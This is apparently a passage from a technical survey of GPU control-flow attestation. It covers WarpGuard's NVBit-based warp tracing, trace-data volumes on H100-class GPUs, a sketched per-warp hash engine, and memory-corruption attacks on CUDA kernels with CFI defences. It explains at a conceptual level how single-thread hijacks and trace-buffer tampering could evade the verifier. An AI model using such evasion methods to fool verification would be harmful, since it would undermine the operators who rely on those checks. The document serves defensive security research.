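Other vendors' profilers work at different levels of detail. Google's XProf displays a timeline of the compiled operations, such as matrix multiplications, that run on its tensor processing units (TPUs). A verifier could use this timeline much like a launch log to check the order of the work. For Intel GPUs, the VTune profiler samples hardware counters and shows where threads stall. GTPin, also for Intel GPUs, inserts recording code into a kernel's machine code. This code can run in every thread on every part of the GPU, so it avoids the one-CU limit of AMD's hardware, but it slows the kernel down.

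## WarpGuard, control-flow attestation by added tracing code

WarpGuard attests control flow on NVIDIA GPUs by inserting tracing code into kernels, much as GTPin inserts recording code on Intel GPUs. Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues from NVIDIA, Oxford and Southampton published it in July 2026. They designed it for embedded devices on which a CPU and a GPU share safety-critical work. Their prototype runs on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA computer with an eight-core Arm CPU, an Ampere GPU and 8 gigabytes of memory that both processors use.

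The prover's evidence covers the CPU program, each kernel launch and the path of each warp. The verifier compares this evidence with a reference that the developers prepared from a trusted copy of the program.

### How NVBit adds code to a kernel

WarpGuard inserts its GPU tracing code with NVBit, a dynamic binary instrumentation tool that NVIDIA researchers presented in *NVBit* (2019). NVBit works directly on SASS and needs no source code, so it can trace closed-source libraries such as TensorRT, which runs trained neural networks on NVIDIA GPUs.

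1. The application loads a library, the NVBit tool, into its own process. NVBit notifies the tool at the start and end of every call to the CUDA driver.
2. When the application is about to launch a kernel for the first time, the tool reads the kernel's SASS and chooses where to insert calls to its own function.
3. NVBit generates a new version of the kernel. At each chosen point, this version saves the kernel's registers, jumps to the inserted function and then restores the registers.
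4. The GPU runs the new version, and later launches of the same kernel reuse it.

Chaudhuri's IIT Kanpur lecture notes, *NVBit*, identify two main sources of overhead. Generating the new version takes time once per kernel, while the inserted function takes time at every execution and usually adds more overhead.

The tool can also switch between the original kernel and the modified one at each launch, which helps developers profile only part of a program. But in an attestation system, anyone who controls the tool can turn off tracing for a particular launch, so the tool is part of the TCB. NVIDIA's *NVBit* project page describes it as a research prototype with no guarantee of support.

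### One record per warp and block

WarpGuard inserts a call at the first instruction of every basic block. Whenever a warp enters a block, the lowest-numbered active thread writes a record and the other threads return immediately. Each record takes 16 bytes:

| Field | Size | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Function index | 32 bits | Which of the kernel's functions the warp is in |
| Block offset | 32 bits | Where the block starts within that function |
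| SM number | 16 bits | Which SM the warp is running on |
| Warp number | 16 bits | Which warp it is on that SM |
| Active mask | 32 bits | Which of the 32 threads are executing |

Suppose that a full warp runs the toy program as a single function, function 0. Threads 0, 1 and 2 have requests from administrators and go to B, while the other 29 threads go to C. Each block contains four instructions of 16 bytes, so the blocks start 64 bytes apart. If the warp is number 12 on SM 5 and the hardware runs C first, WarpGuard writes these records:

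| Record | Block | Offset | SM, warp | Active mask (hexadecimal) | Thread that writes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | 5, 12 | FFFFFFFF | 0 |
| 2 | C | 128 | 5, 12 | FFFFFFF8 | 3 |
| 3 | B | 64 | 5, 12 | 00000007 | 0 |
| 4 | D | 192 | 5, 12 | FFFFFFFF | 0 |
| 5 | E | 256 | 5, 12 | FFFFFFFF | 0 |

The lowest bit of the mask stands for thread 0, so a mask of 7 means threads 0 to 2. These records show which threads ran the privileged command, while AMD's decoded instruction records don't.

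The five records take 80 bytes. If every thread wrote its own record at each of its four blocks, the warp would produce 128 records, or 2,048 bytes. WarpGuard's method reduces the volume by a factor of about 26 here, and by 32 when all threads take the same path. The reduction shrinks as a warp splits into more paths. *Characterizing Warp Divergence from Pascal to Blackwell* (Dale, 2026) found that when a warp splits into k equal paths, an average of 32/k threads are active at a time. WarpGuard writes one record per block on each path, so in such a region it reduces the volume by a factor of only 32/k, which means no reduction when all 32 threads take different paths.

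WarpGuard collects records in a buffer and sends them to the CPU in batches, because writing each record straight to the CPU would hold up every warp. Each SM has its own buffer, which reduces the time warps spend waiting for one another. When the kernel ends, a small extra kernel empties the buffers.

The records do not include the thread block to which a warp belongs, and warps that run one after another can have the same SM and warp number. An A100 holds 6,912 warps at once. The earlier launch with 4,096 thread blocks has 32,768 warps, so each pair of numbers would be used almost five times on average. A verifier can check the paths but cannot tell from these fields which part of the data a suspicious warp was processing.

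### Tying each launch to its place in the CPU program

A kernel's trace is of little use if an attacker has launched the wrong kernel. On the CPU, WarpGuard uses DynamoRIO, a tool similar to NVBit, to record the program's path. It also records the *call site* of each kernel launch, the address of the instruction that requests it. On some Arm systems, all launches pass through the same piece of code, so WarpGuard has to record the jump to that code.

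Just before a launch, the prover sends the verifier a launch record with four parts:

- a counter that increases with every launch
- a hash of the kernel's code
- the number of thread blocks and of threads per block
- the CPU thread and call site that requested the launch

The prover attaches the same counter to the kernel's trace, so the verifier knows which launch it belongs to.

The verifier's reference is a combined graph, CFG_comp = (CFG_cpu, G, P). CFG_cpu is the control-flow graph of the CPU program, G is the set of graphs for its kernels, and P is a set of *launch-site policies* that connect them. Each policy specifies which kernel a call site may launch and with what dimensions. In the earlier four-kernel example, the policy for the third call site would allow only Activate, with 4,096 blocks of 256 threads. If an attacker launched Normalise there, the verifier would reject the launch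 even though G contains that kernel's graph. The policies work even when the number of launches depends on the input, because the CPU trace shows which call sites the program reached and in what order.

Lindenmeier and colleagues distinguish five classes of attack:

| Class | What the attacker does | Intended check | Status in the prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Redirects the CPU program | CPU trace against its graph | Collects the trace but does not check it |
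| B | Redirects execution inside a kernel | Warp records against the kernel's graph | Detected one test attack |
| C | Alters a kernel before it reaches the GPU | Kernel hash against known hashes | Manual inspection; no attack tested |
| D | Launches a genuine kernel at the wrong call site | Kernel hash against the site's policy | Manual inspection; no attack tested |
| E | Changes the number of blocks or threads | Dimensions against the site's policy | Manual inspection; no attack tested |

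The prototype contains no launch-site policies. It prints a summary of the launches, which a person must compare with the expected launches. Lindenmeier and colleagues leave automatic checking to future work and rely on established systems for the CPU trace. The launch record leaves out the kernels' arguments, as does the four-kernel launch log.

#### What the kernel hash covers

Detecting altered kernels depends on the hash, which the paper describes as covering the offset and opcode of every instruction in the kernel and the functions it can reach. An opcode identifies the operation, such as addition, but not its registers or constants. If the hash covers only offsets and opcodes, an attacker could make an instruction add 10 instead of 1 without changing the hash. Elsewhere, the paper states that the hash covers all instruction bytes, which would catch this change. The two descriptions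 conflict unless "opcode" means the whole encoded instruction.

The hash function is also weak. The design calls for cryptographic hashes, but the prototype uses FNV-1a with a 64-bit result. For each byte, FNV-1a combines the byte with the current value and multiplies by a fixed number. An attacker can reverse both steps, and with enough freely chosen instructions could build a malicious kernel that has the expected hash. Replacing FNV-1a with a standard cryptographic hash over the full machine code would solve both problems. This should add little overhead, since the prover computes the hash only once per kernel.

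### What the verifier lets through

For each warp record, the verifier checks that the block exists in the kernel's graph. It then finds the previous record of the same warp with the same active mask and checks that the graph has an edge between the two blocks.

Divergence requires exceptions to the edge check, because A-C-B-D-E is a legitimate sequence of records but not a path in the graph. The verifier treats the first record with a new partial mask as the start of a diverged group and does not require an edge to it. When a record with the full mask arrives while diverged groups are still open, the verifier treats them as rejoined and skips the edge check again. In the example, the first exception covers records 2 and 3 and the second covers record 4, so the verifier checks only the jump from D to E.

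This is enough to catch an attack that redirects a whole group. If all 29 threads in C jumped to B, their mask would stay the same, and the graph has no edge from C to B. But suppose that only thread 5 has the oversized request that overwrites its return address. It leaves its group and enters B alone:

| Record | Block | Active mask | Edge check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | FFFFFFFF | First record |
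| 2 | C | FFFFFFF8 | Skipped, new group |
| 3 | B | 00000007 | Skipped, new group |
| 4 | B | 00000020 | Skipped, new group |
| 5 | D | FFFFFFFF | Skipped, groups rejoin |
| 6 | E | FFFFFFFF | Passes |

Under the rules as the paper describes them, this trace would pass, even though an ordinary user's thread ran the privileged command. Lindenmeier and colleagues argue that tracking each group separately prevents one group from masking a violation in another, but here the hijack creates the new group. They do not report testing this case.

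Single-thread hijacks are possible in practice. Santos-Grueiro (2026) included one in the tests of an unrelated CFI system, also named WarpGuard. That system checks each thread's return address separately by default.

The records in Lindenmeier and colleagues' WarpGuard contain enough information for a verifier to do something similar. It could use the masks to follow thread 5, whose path is A-C-B-D-E, and reject the jump from C to B. Checking every thread separately could require up to 32 times as many edge checks, but the verifier could check threads separately only in regions where a warp diverges.

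A per-thread check would also suit newer GPUs better. Dale compiled 38 test kernels for several generations and found that Blackwell's compiler can place early merge points, where only some of a warp's threads rejoin and the full mask does not return. Under WarpGuard's rules, the verifier could treat the merged threads as another new group and skip another check.

The kernel graphs are imprecise as well. After a function ends, the verifier accepts a return to any place that could have called it, because it does not track which call came last. If a block ends in an indirect jump, the verifier accepts any next block and only reports that the jump occurred. Lindenmeier and colleagues found no such jumps in their test programs, but current AI kernels contain them. *Warpline* (Yin, Grover and Zhou, 2026) describes a matrix multiplication kernel for the language model Llama 3.1 in which four warps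 use an indirect jump to reach their separate tasks.

### The one hijack in the tests

To test a class B attack, Lindenmeier and colleagues adapted a published return-address attack to the Jetson. The kernel k1 calls the function sum1, which writes to an array at a position the attacker chooses. If that position is past the end of the array, the write can replace sum1's return address with the address of sum2, a function the program should never run. The sum2 function adds 10 to a buffer, instead of the 1 that sum1 adds.

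In the normal run, all records passed. In the attack run, the graph contained the blocks of sum2 but no edge to them from the end of sum1, so the verifier reported a violation.

The team had to modify the program to make this work. WarpGuard instruments only the kernel and the functions it can reach through normal calls, and k1 never called sum2, so they added a call to sum2 that never executes. Without it, sum2 would have contained no tracing code, and the jump would have left no record there. The verifier might still have detected a strange transition once execution returned to traced code, but the paper does not test this.

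An attacker could also jump to the middle of a basic block, as return-oriented programming often does. WarpGuard's tracing code runs only at the start of a block, so the warp would produce no record until it reached the start of another block. Santos-Grueiro's CFI system checks the return address just before the return instruction uses it. If WarpGuard recorded the address at that point, the trace would reveal jumps to the middle of a block and to functions without tracing code.

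### Slowdown on the Jetson

Lindenmeier and colleagues measured WarpGuard on SPECaccel 2023, a set of GPU programs designed for servers, and on eight neural networks running in TensorRT. They tested it with records at every basic block and with records only at the start of each function.

| Test programs | Slowdown, every block | Slowdown, function starts only |
|---|---|---|
| SPECaccel | 2.4 to 128 times (mean 39.3) | 1.2 to 113 times (mean 26.7) |
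| Eight TensorRT networks | 15.5 to 120 times | 1.9 to 6.9 times |

Three SPECaccel programs needed more memory than the Jetson has, and the team ran the others with the suite's small test inputs. The small inputs probably exaggerate the slowdown, because instrumenting each kernel takes up a larger share of a short run. The program spF normally takes 0.56 seconds. With block-level tracing it took about 72 seconds, of which NVBit spent 63.7 generating new kernels. In contrast, ilbdc launches one kernel 1,000 times and normally runs for 17.8 seconds. Instrumentation took only 0.7 seconds, and the program ran 2.4 times slower overall.

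In programs with long kernels, the calls at each block account for more of the slowdown. The program md has only three kernels but produced 2.52 billion records, about 40 gigabytes. It ran 9.3 times slower with block-level tracing and 1.3 times slower with function-level tracing.

The neural networks varied just as widely. With block-level tracing, ResNet-50, an image classifier, processed 20.5 images per second, and the smaller MobileNet processed 34.9. The object detector YOLOv3-Tiny processed only 0.22. It wrote 1.2 million records per launch, and an image-enlarging network wrote 3.2 million, more than the CPU could forward or check fast enough. The other six networks wrote between 1,700 and 42,000. Function-level tracing raised ResNet-50 to 82.1 images per second and MobileNet to 104.9.

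Lindenmeier and colleagues consider function-level tracing practical for embedded devices because they assume that most hijacks will show up when execution moves between functions. But this kind of tracing misses branches inside a function. Compilers often inline small functions, which means copying their code directly into the caller. If the toy program's compiler inlined B and C, function-level tracing would produce the same record for an administrator and an ordinary user.

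#### Why the instrumentation costs more than the tracing

To find the source of the slowdown, the team replaced the tracing function with an empty one. The SPECaccel programs ran almost as slowly as before. In smaller tests, NVBit alone, with the empty function, slowed the program by up to about five times. DynamoRIO alone had a similar effect while it recorded the CPU program's path.

NVBit has to save and restore registers around every call, even if the called function is empty. All active threads do this, although only one writes a record. Santos-Grueiro found a similar pattern on a laptop GPU. Programs that normally ran for at least 50 milliseconds took 9 to 10 times as long under the NVBit version of the CFI system. Beyond the basic overhead of the inserted calls, each security step added less than 1.3 percent.

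#### Cheaper ways to insert code

Two profiling tools from autumn 2026 avoid these calls by placing their instructions directly among the kernel's own. *Xtrace* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) looks for registers whose values the kernel no longer needs at the insertion point, inserts the recording instructions there, and adjusts the timing information in the machine code so that the kernel still works correctly. On H100, B300 and MI300X GPUs, it slowed major AI kernels by 0.7 to 5.4 percent when recording every memory access.

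Yin and colleagues report a median slowdown of 1.2 percent for 35 kernels on a B200. *Warpline* groups points that a warp always passes in sequence. It sets up the record once per group and stores only a time for each point, because the position in the record identifies the point. In the Llama kernel, this reduced the code for five events from 25 instructions to 13. *Warpline* also worked on three closed-source kernels from NVIDIA's libraries, slowing them by 0.2 to 3.1 percent.

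These results suggest that much of WarpGuard's slowdown is avoidable, but they are not directly comparable to WarpGuard's because both tools record selected events for performance analysis, and neither records the active mask at every basic block. *Warpline* also saves space by assuming that warps follow the expected path within a group, an assumption that an attestation system cannot make.

Huang and colleagues count 85 basic blocks and 2,432 instructions in FlashAttention-3, a widely used AI kernel. Their example for recording memory accesses uses seven instructions. As a rough estimate of full coverage, putting seven instructions in each block would add 595, making the code about a quarter longer. The effect on speed would depend mainly on how often the kernel runs each block and how much data it writes.

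If developers inserted the tracing code in advance, the verifier could also know the hash of the kernel that the GPU should run, including that code. Currently, NVBit generates the traced kernel on the device during the run, and WarpGuard hashes the kernel without the added code.

### Who could falsify the trace

WarpGuard trusts the operating system and the GPU driver. The operating system must provide the launch counter and an authenticated connection to the verifier, and the prover ties its report to a fresh challenge. Lindenmeier and colleagues describe these assumptions as consistent with earlier work on CPUs, including C-FLAT. But C-FLAT takes and signs its measurements in TrustZone's secure world, whereas WarpGuard has no equivalent protected component for the GPU's records. This may be acceptable if the device's owner is honest and only worries about malicious input. It would not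 satisfy a verifier who distrusts the machine's operator, since the operator could invent the whole trace.

The prototype weakens the separation further because its prover is part of the NVBit tool and runs inside the application's process. An attacker who has taken over the application might be able to change launch records before the prover sends them. This matters for Class D and E attacks, which the launch records should detect, because they start from some control over the application. Lindenmeier and colleagues suggest moving the prover to a separate process, but their reason is to improve performance.

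A hijacked kernel could also tamper with the trace, because NVBit's buffers are in memory that the kernel can write to. The attacker could make a forbidden jump and then erase or replace the record before the CPU reads it. Lindenmeier and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that the buffer is harder to find because it can be anywhere in a large address space, and that smaller buffers leave less time for an attack. They call this a probabilistic guarantee rather than a cryptographic one. However, the inserted code has to contain the buffer's address, so an attacker who can read that code could find the buffer without guessing.

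Santos-Grueiro's CFI system makes the stricter assumption that an attacker can change any record in ordinary GPU memory. It attaches an authentication code, computed with a secret key, to each stored return address and rejects a record if the code does not match. WarpGuard could protect its trace in a similar way, but current GPUs have no hardware-protected place for such a key, so Santos-Grueiro's design has to assume that a compromised kernel cannot read the key.

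WarpGuard also excludes attacks that inject new code into GPU memory, as well as programs that modify their own code. Lindenmeier and colleagues leave support for kernels compiled at run time to future work. AI frameworks such as PyTorch and TensorFlow can generate these kernels while a program is running, so developers cannot prepare control-flow graphs for them in advance. NVBit could still instrument the kernels when they load, but the verifier would have no graph to compare the traces with. A trusted compiler might solve this by producing a signed graph along with each new kernel.

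### Two proposals for new hardware

Lindenmeier and colleagues propose two kinds of GPU hardware that could replace the inserted tracing code. The first is a hash engine, which would combine the blocks a kernel executes into a hash and send only that hash to the verifier. They considered doing this in software, but computing the hashes on the SMs slowed the program too much.

A hash engine would greatly reduce the amount of data and remove the need to store a full trace securely. But, as with C-FLAT, the verifier would need every acceptable hash in advance. A wrong hash would not show where the execution went wrong, and the verifier could not check a long kernel until it had finished. The engine would also need separate hashes for different warps, because the order in which warps execute varies between honest runs.

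The second proposal would have the GPU write its trace directly into the prover's protected CPU memory. The kernel could not alter the records there, and the verifier would still receive the full path. This hardware would resemble AMD's thread trace, but with a protected destination. It would also need protected controls, so the application could not switch it off, and enough bandwidth to carry the trace without losing data. Lindenmeier and colleagues expect that WarpGuard could use either kind of hardware without major changes to its protocol.

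They also recommend making writable memory non-executable on GPUs, as it already is on most CPUs. This would block injected code but not the attack on sum1, which uses only code already in the program.

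## How much trace data one H100 would produce

On two of the eight neural networks, WarpGuard's records overwhelmed the CPU of a small embedded computer. An H100 executes far more instructions per second, so recording a full trace might be impractical even if NVIDIA built hardware for it. The estimates below are calculated from published hardware data and profiler readings, not measured from an actual trace.

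### The ceiling

If a tracer writes one record each time a warp enters a basic block, then

data rate = SMs × schedulers per SM × clock speed × issue rate × (1 / instructions per block) × bytes per record.

The issue rate is the average number of warp instructions a scheduler issues per clock cycle. *Concurrent Use of FP32 and FP64 Computing Units on GPUs* (2026) reports that each SM has four schedulers and that each scheduler issues at most one warp instruction per cycle. The issue rate therefore cannot exceed 1.

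NVIDIA (2022) lists 132 SMs for the main version of the H100 and 114 for the version that fits a standard PCIe slot. With 132 SMs and a clock speed of 1.8 GHz, the ceiling is

132 × 4 × 1.8 billion ≈ 950 billion warp instructions per second.

*Over the Memory Wall, Into the Instruction Wall* (Hepkema, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula for a GH200, which contains a similar GPU. The paper reports a measured clock speed of 1.96 GHz and a result of 1,037 billion.

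With ten instructions per block and WarpGuard's 16-byte records, the H100 would produce 1.52 terabytes per second (TB/s) of trace data, enough to fill its 80 gigabytes of memory in 53 milliseconds. At one bit per block, as in a compressed CPU trace, it would produce 11.9 gigabytes per second (GB/s).

If divergence meant that one block in 20 also needed a 32-bit active mask, the average would rise to 2.6 bits per block and the data rate to 31 GB/s.

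### Issue rates and block lengths in AI kernels

AI kernels stay well below the ceiling because their warps spend most of their time waiting. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues, 2026) profiled four language models on an H100 with 132 SMs. In one matrix multiplication, while Llama 3 8B was processing long prompts, each warp issued an instruction every 20.85 cycles on average. Such kernels kept about 9 warps active per SM, so an SM issued about 9 / 20.85 = 0.43 instructions per cycle, or 11 percent of the ceiling of 4.

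The GPU was still doing a lot of computation, because a single instruction to Hopper's tensor cores, the units that multiply matrices, can perform 64 × 256 × 16 = 262,144 multiplications.

When the models generated text one token at a time, the warps mostly waited for memory. For Qwen3-14B with a single request, these waits alone took 26 cycles per issued instruction, which kept the issue rate below 9 percent of the ceiling.

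AI kernels also have long basic blocks because compilers unroll their loops, writing out several iterations in a row so that the program branches less often. Huang and colleagues counted 2,432 instructions and 85 blocks in FlashAttention-3, an average of about 29 instructions per block. The average during a run could be higher or lower, depending on which blocks run most often.

At 11 percent of the ceiling and 29 instructions per block, an H100 would execute about 3.6 billion blocks per second. A full trace would take 58 GB/s with 16-byte records, or 0.45 GB/s with one bit per block. These figures are rough because they combine the issue rate of a matrix multiplication with the block length of an attention kernel.

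Other programs could produce much more trace data. Hepkema and colleagues found that instruction throughput, not memory, limited most of the database kernels they ran on the GH200. A kernel with ten instructions per block, running at half the H100's maximum instruction throughput, would produce 760 GB/s of 16-byte records.

The next table compares the estimates with the bandwidth available for moving the trace. Yin and Wang measured the encrypted bandwidth on an H200 in CC mode, and the other bandwidth figures come from NVIDIA.

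| Path | Bandwidth | Ceiling, 16 bytes per block | Ceiling, 1 bit per block | AI kernels, 16 bytes per block | AI kernels, 1 bit per block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | 3 TB/s | 51% | 0.4% | 2% | 0.02% |
| NVLink, one direction | 450 GB/s | 338% | 3% | 13% | 0.1% |
| PCIe, one direction | 64 GB/s | 2,400% | 19% | 90% | 0.7% |
| Encrypted PCIe, GPU to CPU | 10.35 GB/s | 14,700% | 115% | 560% | 4% |

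An H100 running AI kernels could easily write the full trace to its own memory, but could not move it to the CPU fast enough in CC mode. An H200 reached 55.14 GB/s with CC mode off. On a B200 with CC mode on, Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB/s and found that extra CPU threads did not help, because only about one CPU core at a time encrypts data for each GPU. Yin and Wang reached 40 GB/s on a B300 by splitting the transfer among several processes, but this is still less than 58 GB/s, and the job also needs the link for its own data.

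### Comparison with published traces

Accel-Sim, a GPU simulator, uses traces that contain every instruction. *LUT Tensor Core* (2024) puts the trace of a ten-second task on an A100 at more than 79 TB, or 7.9 TB per second. This is far more than 58 GB/s, but Accel-Sim records instructions instead of blocks and includes details such as registers. If the A100 also ran at 11 percent of its maximum instruction rate, 7.9 TB/s would be about 120 bytes per instruction, which is plausible for this much detail.

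*Architecting the Next Generation of Asynchronous, Distributed GPUs for the AI Era* (Pan, An and colleagues, 2026) compressed Accel-Sim's traces by a factor of 27.2 on average. If block records compressed equally well, 58 GB/s would shrink to about 2 GB/s and fit through the encrypted link. However, block records contain less repetitive detail, and the GPU would have to compress them before sending.

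Even with this compression, Pan and colleagues consider it impractical to trace every kernel of a large language model, so they trace one of the model's repeating layers and extrapolate to the rest. In a test on Llama 3.1 8B, multiplying one layer's running time by 32 came within 0.97 percent of the measured total for processing the prompt and within 3.06 percent for generating text. That is accurate enough to predict performance, but a verifier cannot assume that the untraced layers ran the same code.

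### From one server to 10,000 GPUs

A large training run multiplies these rates by thousands. The table also includes the earlier launch log, at 1.8 MB/s per GPU. That rate comes from a text-generation test, so the rate for a training run may differ.

| Record | Eight GPUs | 10,000 GPUs | 10,000 GPUs for one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bytes per block | 460 GB/s | 580 TB/s | 50 exabytes |
| 1 bit per block | 3.6 GB/s | 4.5 TB/s | 390 petabytes |
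| Launch log | 14 MB/s | 18 GB/s | 1.5 petabytes |

An exabyte is a million terabytes, so storing the full trace is infeasible, and even the compressed trace would be a huge burden. Traces in *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark built on performance traces of language models, approach 100 gigabytes for runs on more than 500 accelerators and are already expected to need compression or sampling.

An eight-GPU server could avoid storing the trace by checking it immediately. Because encryption speed scales with the number of GPUs, the server's encrypted links could carry about 80 GB/s in total, enough for the compressed trace but not the full one. Alternatively, seven GPUs could send their full traces over NVLink to the eighth, which would check them. They would produce about 400 GB/s, just under the 450 GB/s the eighth GPU can receive. This would use an eighth of the server's computing capacity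 and leave less bandwidth for the job's own communication.

#### The verifier's work

Compression makes a trace smaller but does not reduce the number of jumps the verifier has to check. Assuming a CPU core could check 100 million jumps per second, each H100 would need 36 cores and the training run would need 360,000. Decoding the trace would take more time. AMD's thread-trace decoder, for example, processes only megabytes per second.

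Simulating the whole GPU would be far slower. *GainSight* (2025) estimates that Accel-Sim runs one million to ten million times slower than real hardware, so simulating language model inference could take days to months. Pan and colleagues give the speed of their newer version as "27.5k kilo" warp instructions per second. If this means 27,500, simulating one second of the AI workload estimated above would take 44 days, which is consistent with other published figures. If it means 27.5 million, the simulation would take about an hour.

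A verifier does not need cycle-by-cycle timing, so it could instead rerun the job on trusted GPUs. Repeating the whole training run would take as much computing as the original, while repeating a random 1 percent would take about 100 GPUs running for the same length of time.

### Recording less

The verifier could also ask for less data. The rates below are estimates that assume 16-byte records, except for the hash, which takes 32 bytes per launch.

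| Method | Data rate per H100 | What the record leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Function entries only | Tens of MB/s for some attention kernels | Branches and loops inside functions |
| 1 percent of launches | 0.58 GB/s | Paths in all other launches |
| One SM | 0.44 GB/s | Paths on the other 131 SMs |
| One hash per launch | 0.9 MB/s | The details of the path |

#### Function-level records

Recording only function entries works poorly when a kernel consists of one large function. *Exploiting What NVIDIA Profilers Hide* (2026) profiles a FlashAttention-3 kernel on an H20, a Hopper GPU with 78 SMs. The kernel places one thread block on each SM, with four warps to load data and four to compute. If the compiler has inlined all of the kernel's functions, the trace would have 78 × 8 = 624 records, one for each warp.

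The kernel runs for 359 microseconds, so this amounts to about 28 MB/s. But the records would show only that the warps had started, which is little more than a launch log already shows.

#### Random launches

Tracing a random sample of launches preserves the full detail of each sampled launch. By the same calculation as for AMD's compute units, a tracer that samples 1 percent of launches would have a 95 percent chance of catching an attacker who altered about 300 launches. An attack that needs to alter only one launch would go undetected 99 percent of the time.

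The GPU would still produce data at the full rate during a traced launch. At 58 GB/s, a 359-microsecond kernel would produce about 21 megabytes, which the encrypted link could send in 2 milliseconds, so a small protected buffer would be enough for short kernels. The choice of launches would have to stay secret until each kernel had finished, and the verifier would need a complete launch log to know that the selection was fair.

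#### A single SM

One SM is a poor sample of the whole GPU because SMs can do very different amounts of work. The attention kernel on the H20 divides its work into 128 tiles, so 50 SMs process two tiles and the other 28 process one. The busier SMs execute about twice as many instructions. A verifier who saw an SM process only one tile could not tell whether this was normal without knowing how the kernel assigned tiles to SMs.

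Some SMs may have no work. Siavashi and colleagues found that one matrix multiplication in Llama 3 8B used only 96 of the H100's 132 SMs while generating text. Tracing one SM chosen at random would therefore have a 27 percent chance of recording nothing. Different kernels can also share the GPU. In an example from Pan and colleagues, a communication kernel on an H200 occupied 24 SMs while a matrix multiplication ran on the other 108. As with AMD's thread trace, choosing a new SM at random for each launch would help mainly against large-scale changes.

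### One hash for thousands of warps

Hashing on the chip, as Lindenmeier and colleagues propose, covers every warp and needs very little bandwidth. But a single running hash like C-FLAT's would depend on the order in which warps execute. *Analyzing Modern NVIDIA GPU cores* (2025) shows how easily that order can change. In one experiment, four warps on the same scheduler each ran 32 independent instructions. The scheduler started with the youngest warp, switched to the next one when an instruction was missing from the instruction cache, and later returned to finish the youngest. If the code had already been in the cache, the youngest warp would presumably have run straight through.

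If two warps each pass through four blocks, their records can interleave in 70 ways. With four warps there are about 63 million ways, nearly all of which would give different hashes.

Separate hashes avoid this problem. The following design is a sketch, not an existing system. A hash engine in each SM starts a chain for every warp w and extends it whenever the warp enters a block:

```
start:        h_w = H(nonce, launch number, thread block, warp number)
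each block:   h_w = H(h_w, block address, active mask)
kernel end:   total = h_1 + h_2 + ... + h_n  (mod 2^256)
```

The GPU then signs the total together with the launch record. Addition gives the same result in any order, so the verifier does not need the order in which the warps finished. Each chain includes the warp's identity because otherwise two warps could exchange paths without changing the total.

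A plain sum is weaker than a hash chain because an attacker who controls many warps could search for wrong paths whose hashes add up to the correct total. To prevent this, the engine could include a secret key in each hash, but the verifier would then need the key or a trusted component to compute the expected total. Alternatively, the GPU could store the final hashes in order of thread block and warp number, then hash the list. For the earlier launch of 32,768 warps, the list would take about 1 megabyte.

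The hardware looks feasible at the rates estimated for AI kernels. An SM holds up to 64 warps, and storing their current hashes would take 2 kilobytes, less than 1 percent of its register capacity. An SM would enter a new block every 66 cycles on average. SHA-256, a standard hash function, processes 64 bytes in 64 rounds, so a circuit that did one round per cycle could just keep up if each update fitted into 64 bytes. Bursts of short blocks would require a buffer, more circuits or occasional pauses.

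#### Paths that depend on timing

Even a single warp's hash can differ between honest runs. In recent AI kernels, some warps load data while others compute, and a warp that needs data checks in a loop until the data arrives. Pan and colleagues found nearly the same four-instruction wait loop in every kernel of this kind they examined. The number of iterations depends on timing, and tracing can increase it.

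Their tracer runs each kernel twice, compares the instruction counts to find these loops, and keeps only one pass through each. A hash engine could also ignore repeated passes through wait loops that the compiler had marked. The kernel's code hash would have to cover these marks, or an attacker could mark other loops to hide extra iterations. The hash engine's output would no longer reflect how long a warp had waited, but this rarely matters for checking whether the warp took a permitted path.

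Divergence causes a similar problem because newer GPUs can run the two sides of a branch in either order. The engine could keep a separate chain for each thread where a warp diverges, which would require up to 32 times as much storage there.

The verifier also needs to know the correct hashes. For a matrix multiplication with fixed dimensions, the verifier could run the same kernel on a trusted GPU and record the hash of each warp's path. If branches depend on the data, the trusted GPU would need the same input. To locate the cause of a wrong total, the verifier would have to request a full trace of a repeated run.

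## How much control flow CUDA binaries contain to attest

A record of a warp's path helps a verifier only if an attack or error changes that path. Memory errors can let an attacker send a kernel to code it should never run. But compiled CUDA programs contain few jumps that an attacker could redirect, and the results of many AI kernels depend on data that has no effect on the path.

### How memory errors redirect GPU code

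Programmers write most CUDA kernels in a form of C++, which does not check that a write stays inside its buffer. *Buffer overflow vulnerabilities in CUDA* (Miele, 2015) showed that an overflow on a GPU can overwrite a function pointer, a stored address that the kernel later calls. Early researchers considered return addresses much harder to attack, because the NVIDIA GPUs of the time kept them in an undisclosed location. *GPU Memory Exploitation for Fun and Profit* (Guo, Zhang and Yang, 2024) found that this does not hold for newer GPUs, and demonstrated attacks that inject new code and attacks that reuse code already on the GPU, including return-oriented programming.

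Guo and colleagues used both code injection and code reuse to change the weights of neural networks, the learned numbers that determine a network's output. Injected code could set the weights to chosen values, and in the worst cases accuracy fell to that of random guessing. The code-reuse attack could select which weights to change but not their new values. The new values happened to be close to the old ones, so accuracy barely changed.

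Roels, Jacobs and Volckaert (2025), in *CUDA, Woulda, Shoulda*, made the conditions harder for the attacker. They assumed that the GPU blocks injected code, although current NVIDIA GPUs do not, and that the CPU program has no errors. The only flaw was a memory bug in the GPU code that user input could trigger. They showed that an attacker can still perform arbitrary computations using only code present in every CUDA program. They also found the GPU's existing protections weaker than their CPU counterparts.

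Such attacks need a suitable bug. Guo and colleagues cite an earlier study that found 13 buffer overflows in 7 of 175 GPU programs. By 2024, researchers testing machine-learning frameworks with random inputs had found crashes and wrong results but no exploitable memory errors, though Guo and colleagues think such errors probably exist.

### Checks on returns and indirect jumps

Santos-Grueiro's CFI system, published in June 2026, defends against these attacks. It checks certain jumps just before they happen and stops the kernel if the target is not permitted.

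The policy has to come from SASS, the final machine code, because the source code does not determine which jumps exist. If the toy program's source calls C as a function, the compiler may inline C, which leaves no return to attack. It may instead keep the return and hold the return address in a register, which a memory overflow cannot reach. Or it may save the address in memory, where an overflow might change it.

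Suppose the compiler has kept the call and return, and C should return to D. The CFI system then works as follows.

1. Before the call, it stores a record with the return address D, the call site, the number of nested calls and the thread's number. It adds an authentication code, computed from all four with a secret key.
2. Before C returns, it reads the address that the return instruction is about to use.
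3. It verifies the authentication code and compares the two addresses. If an overflow has replaced D with B, they differ and the kernel stops.

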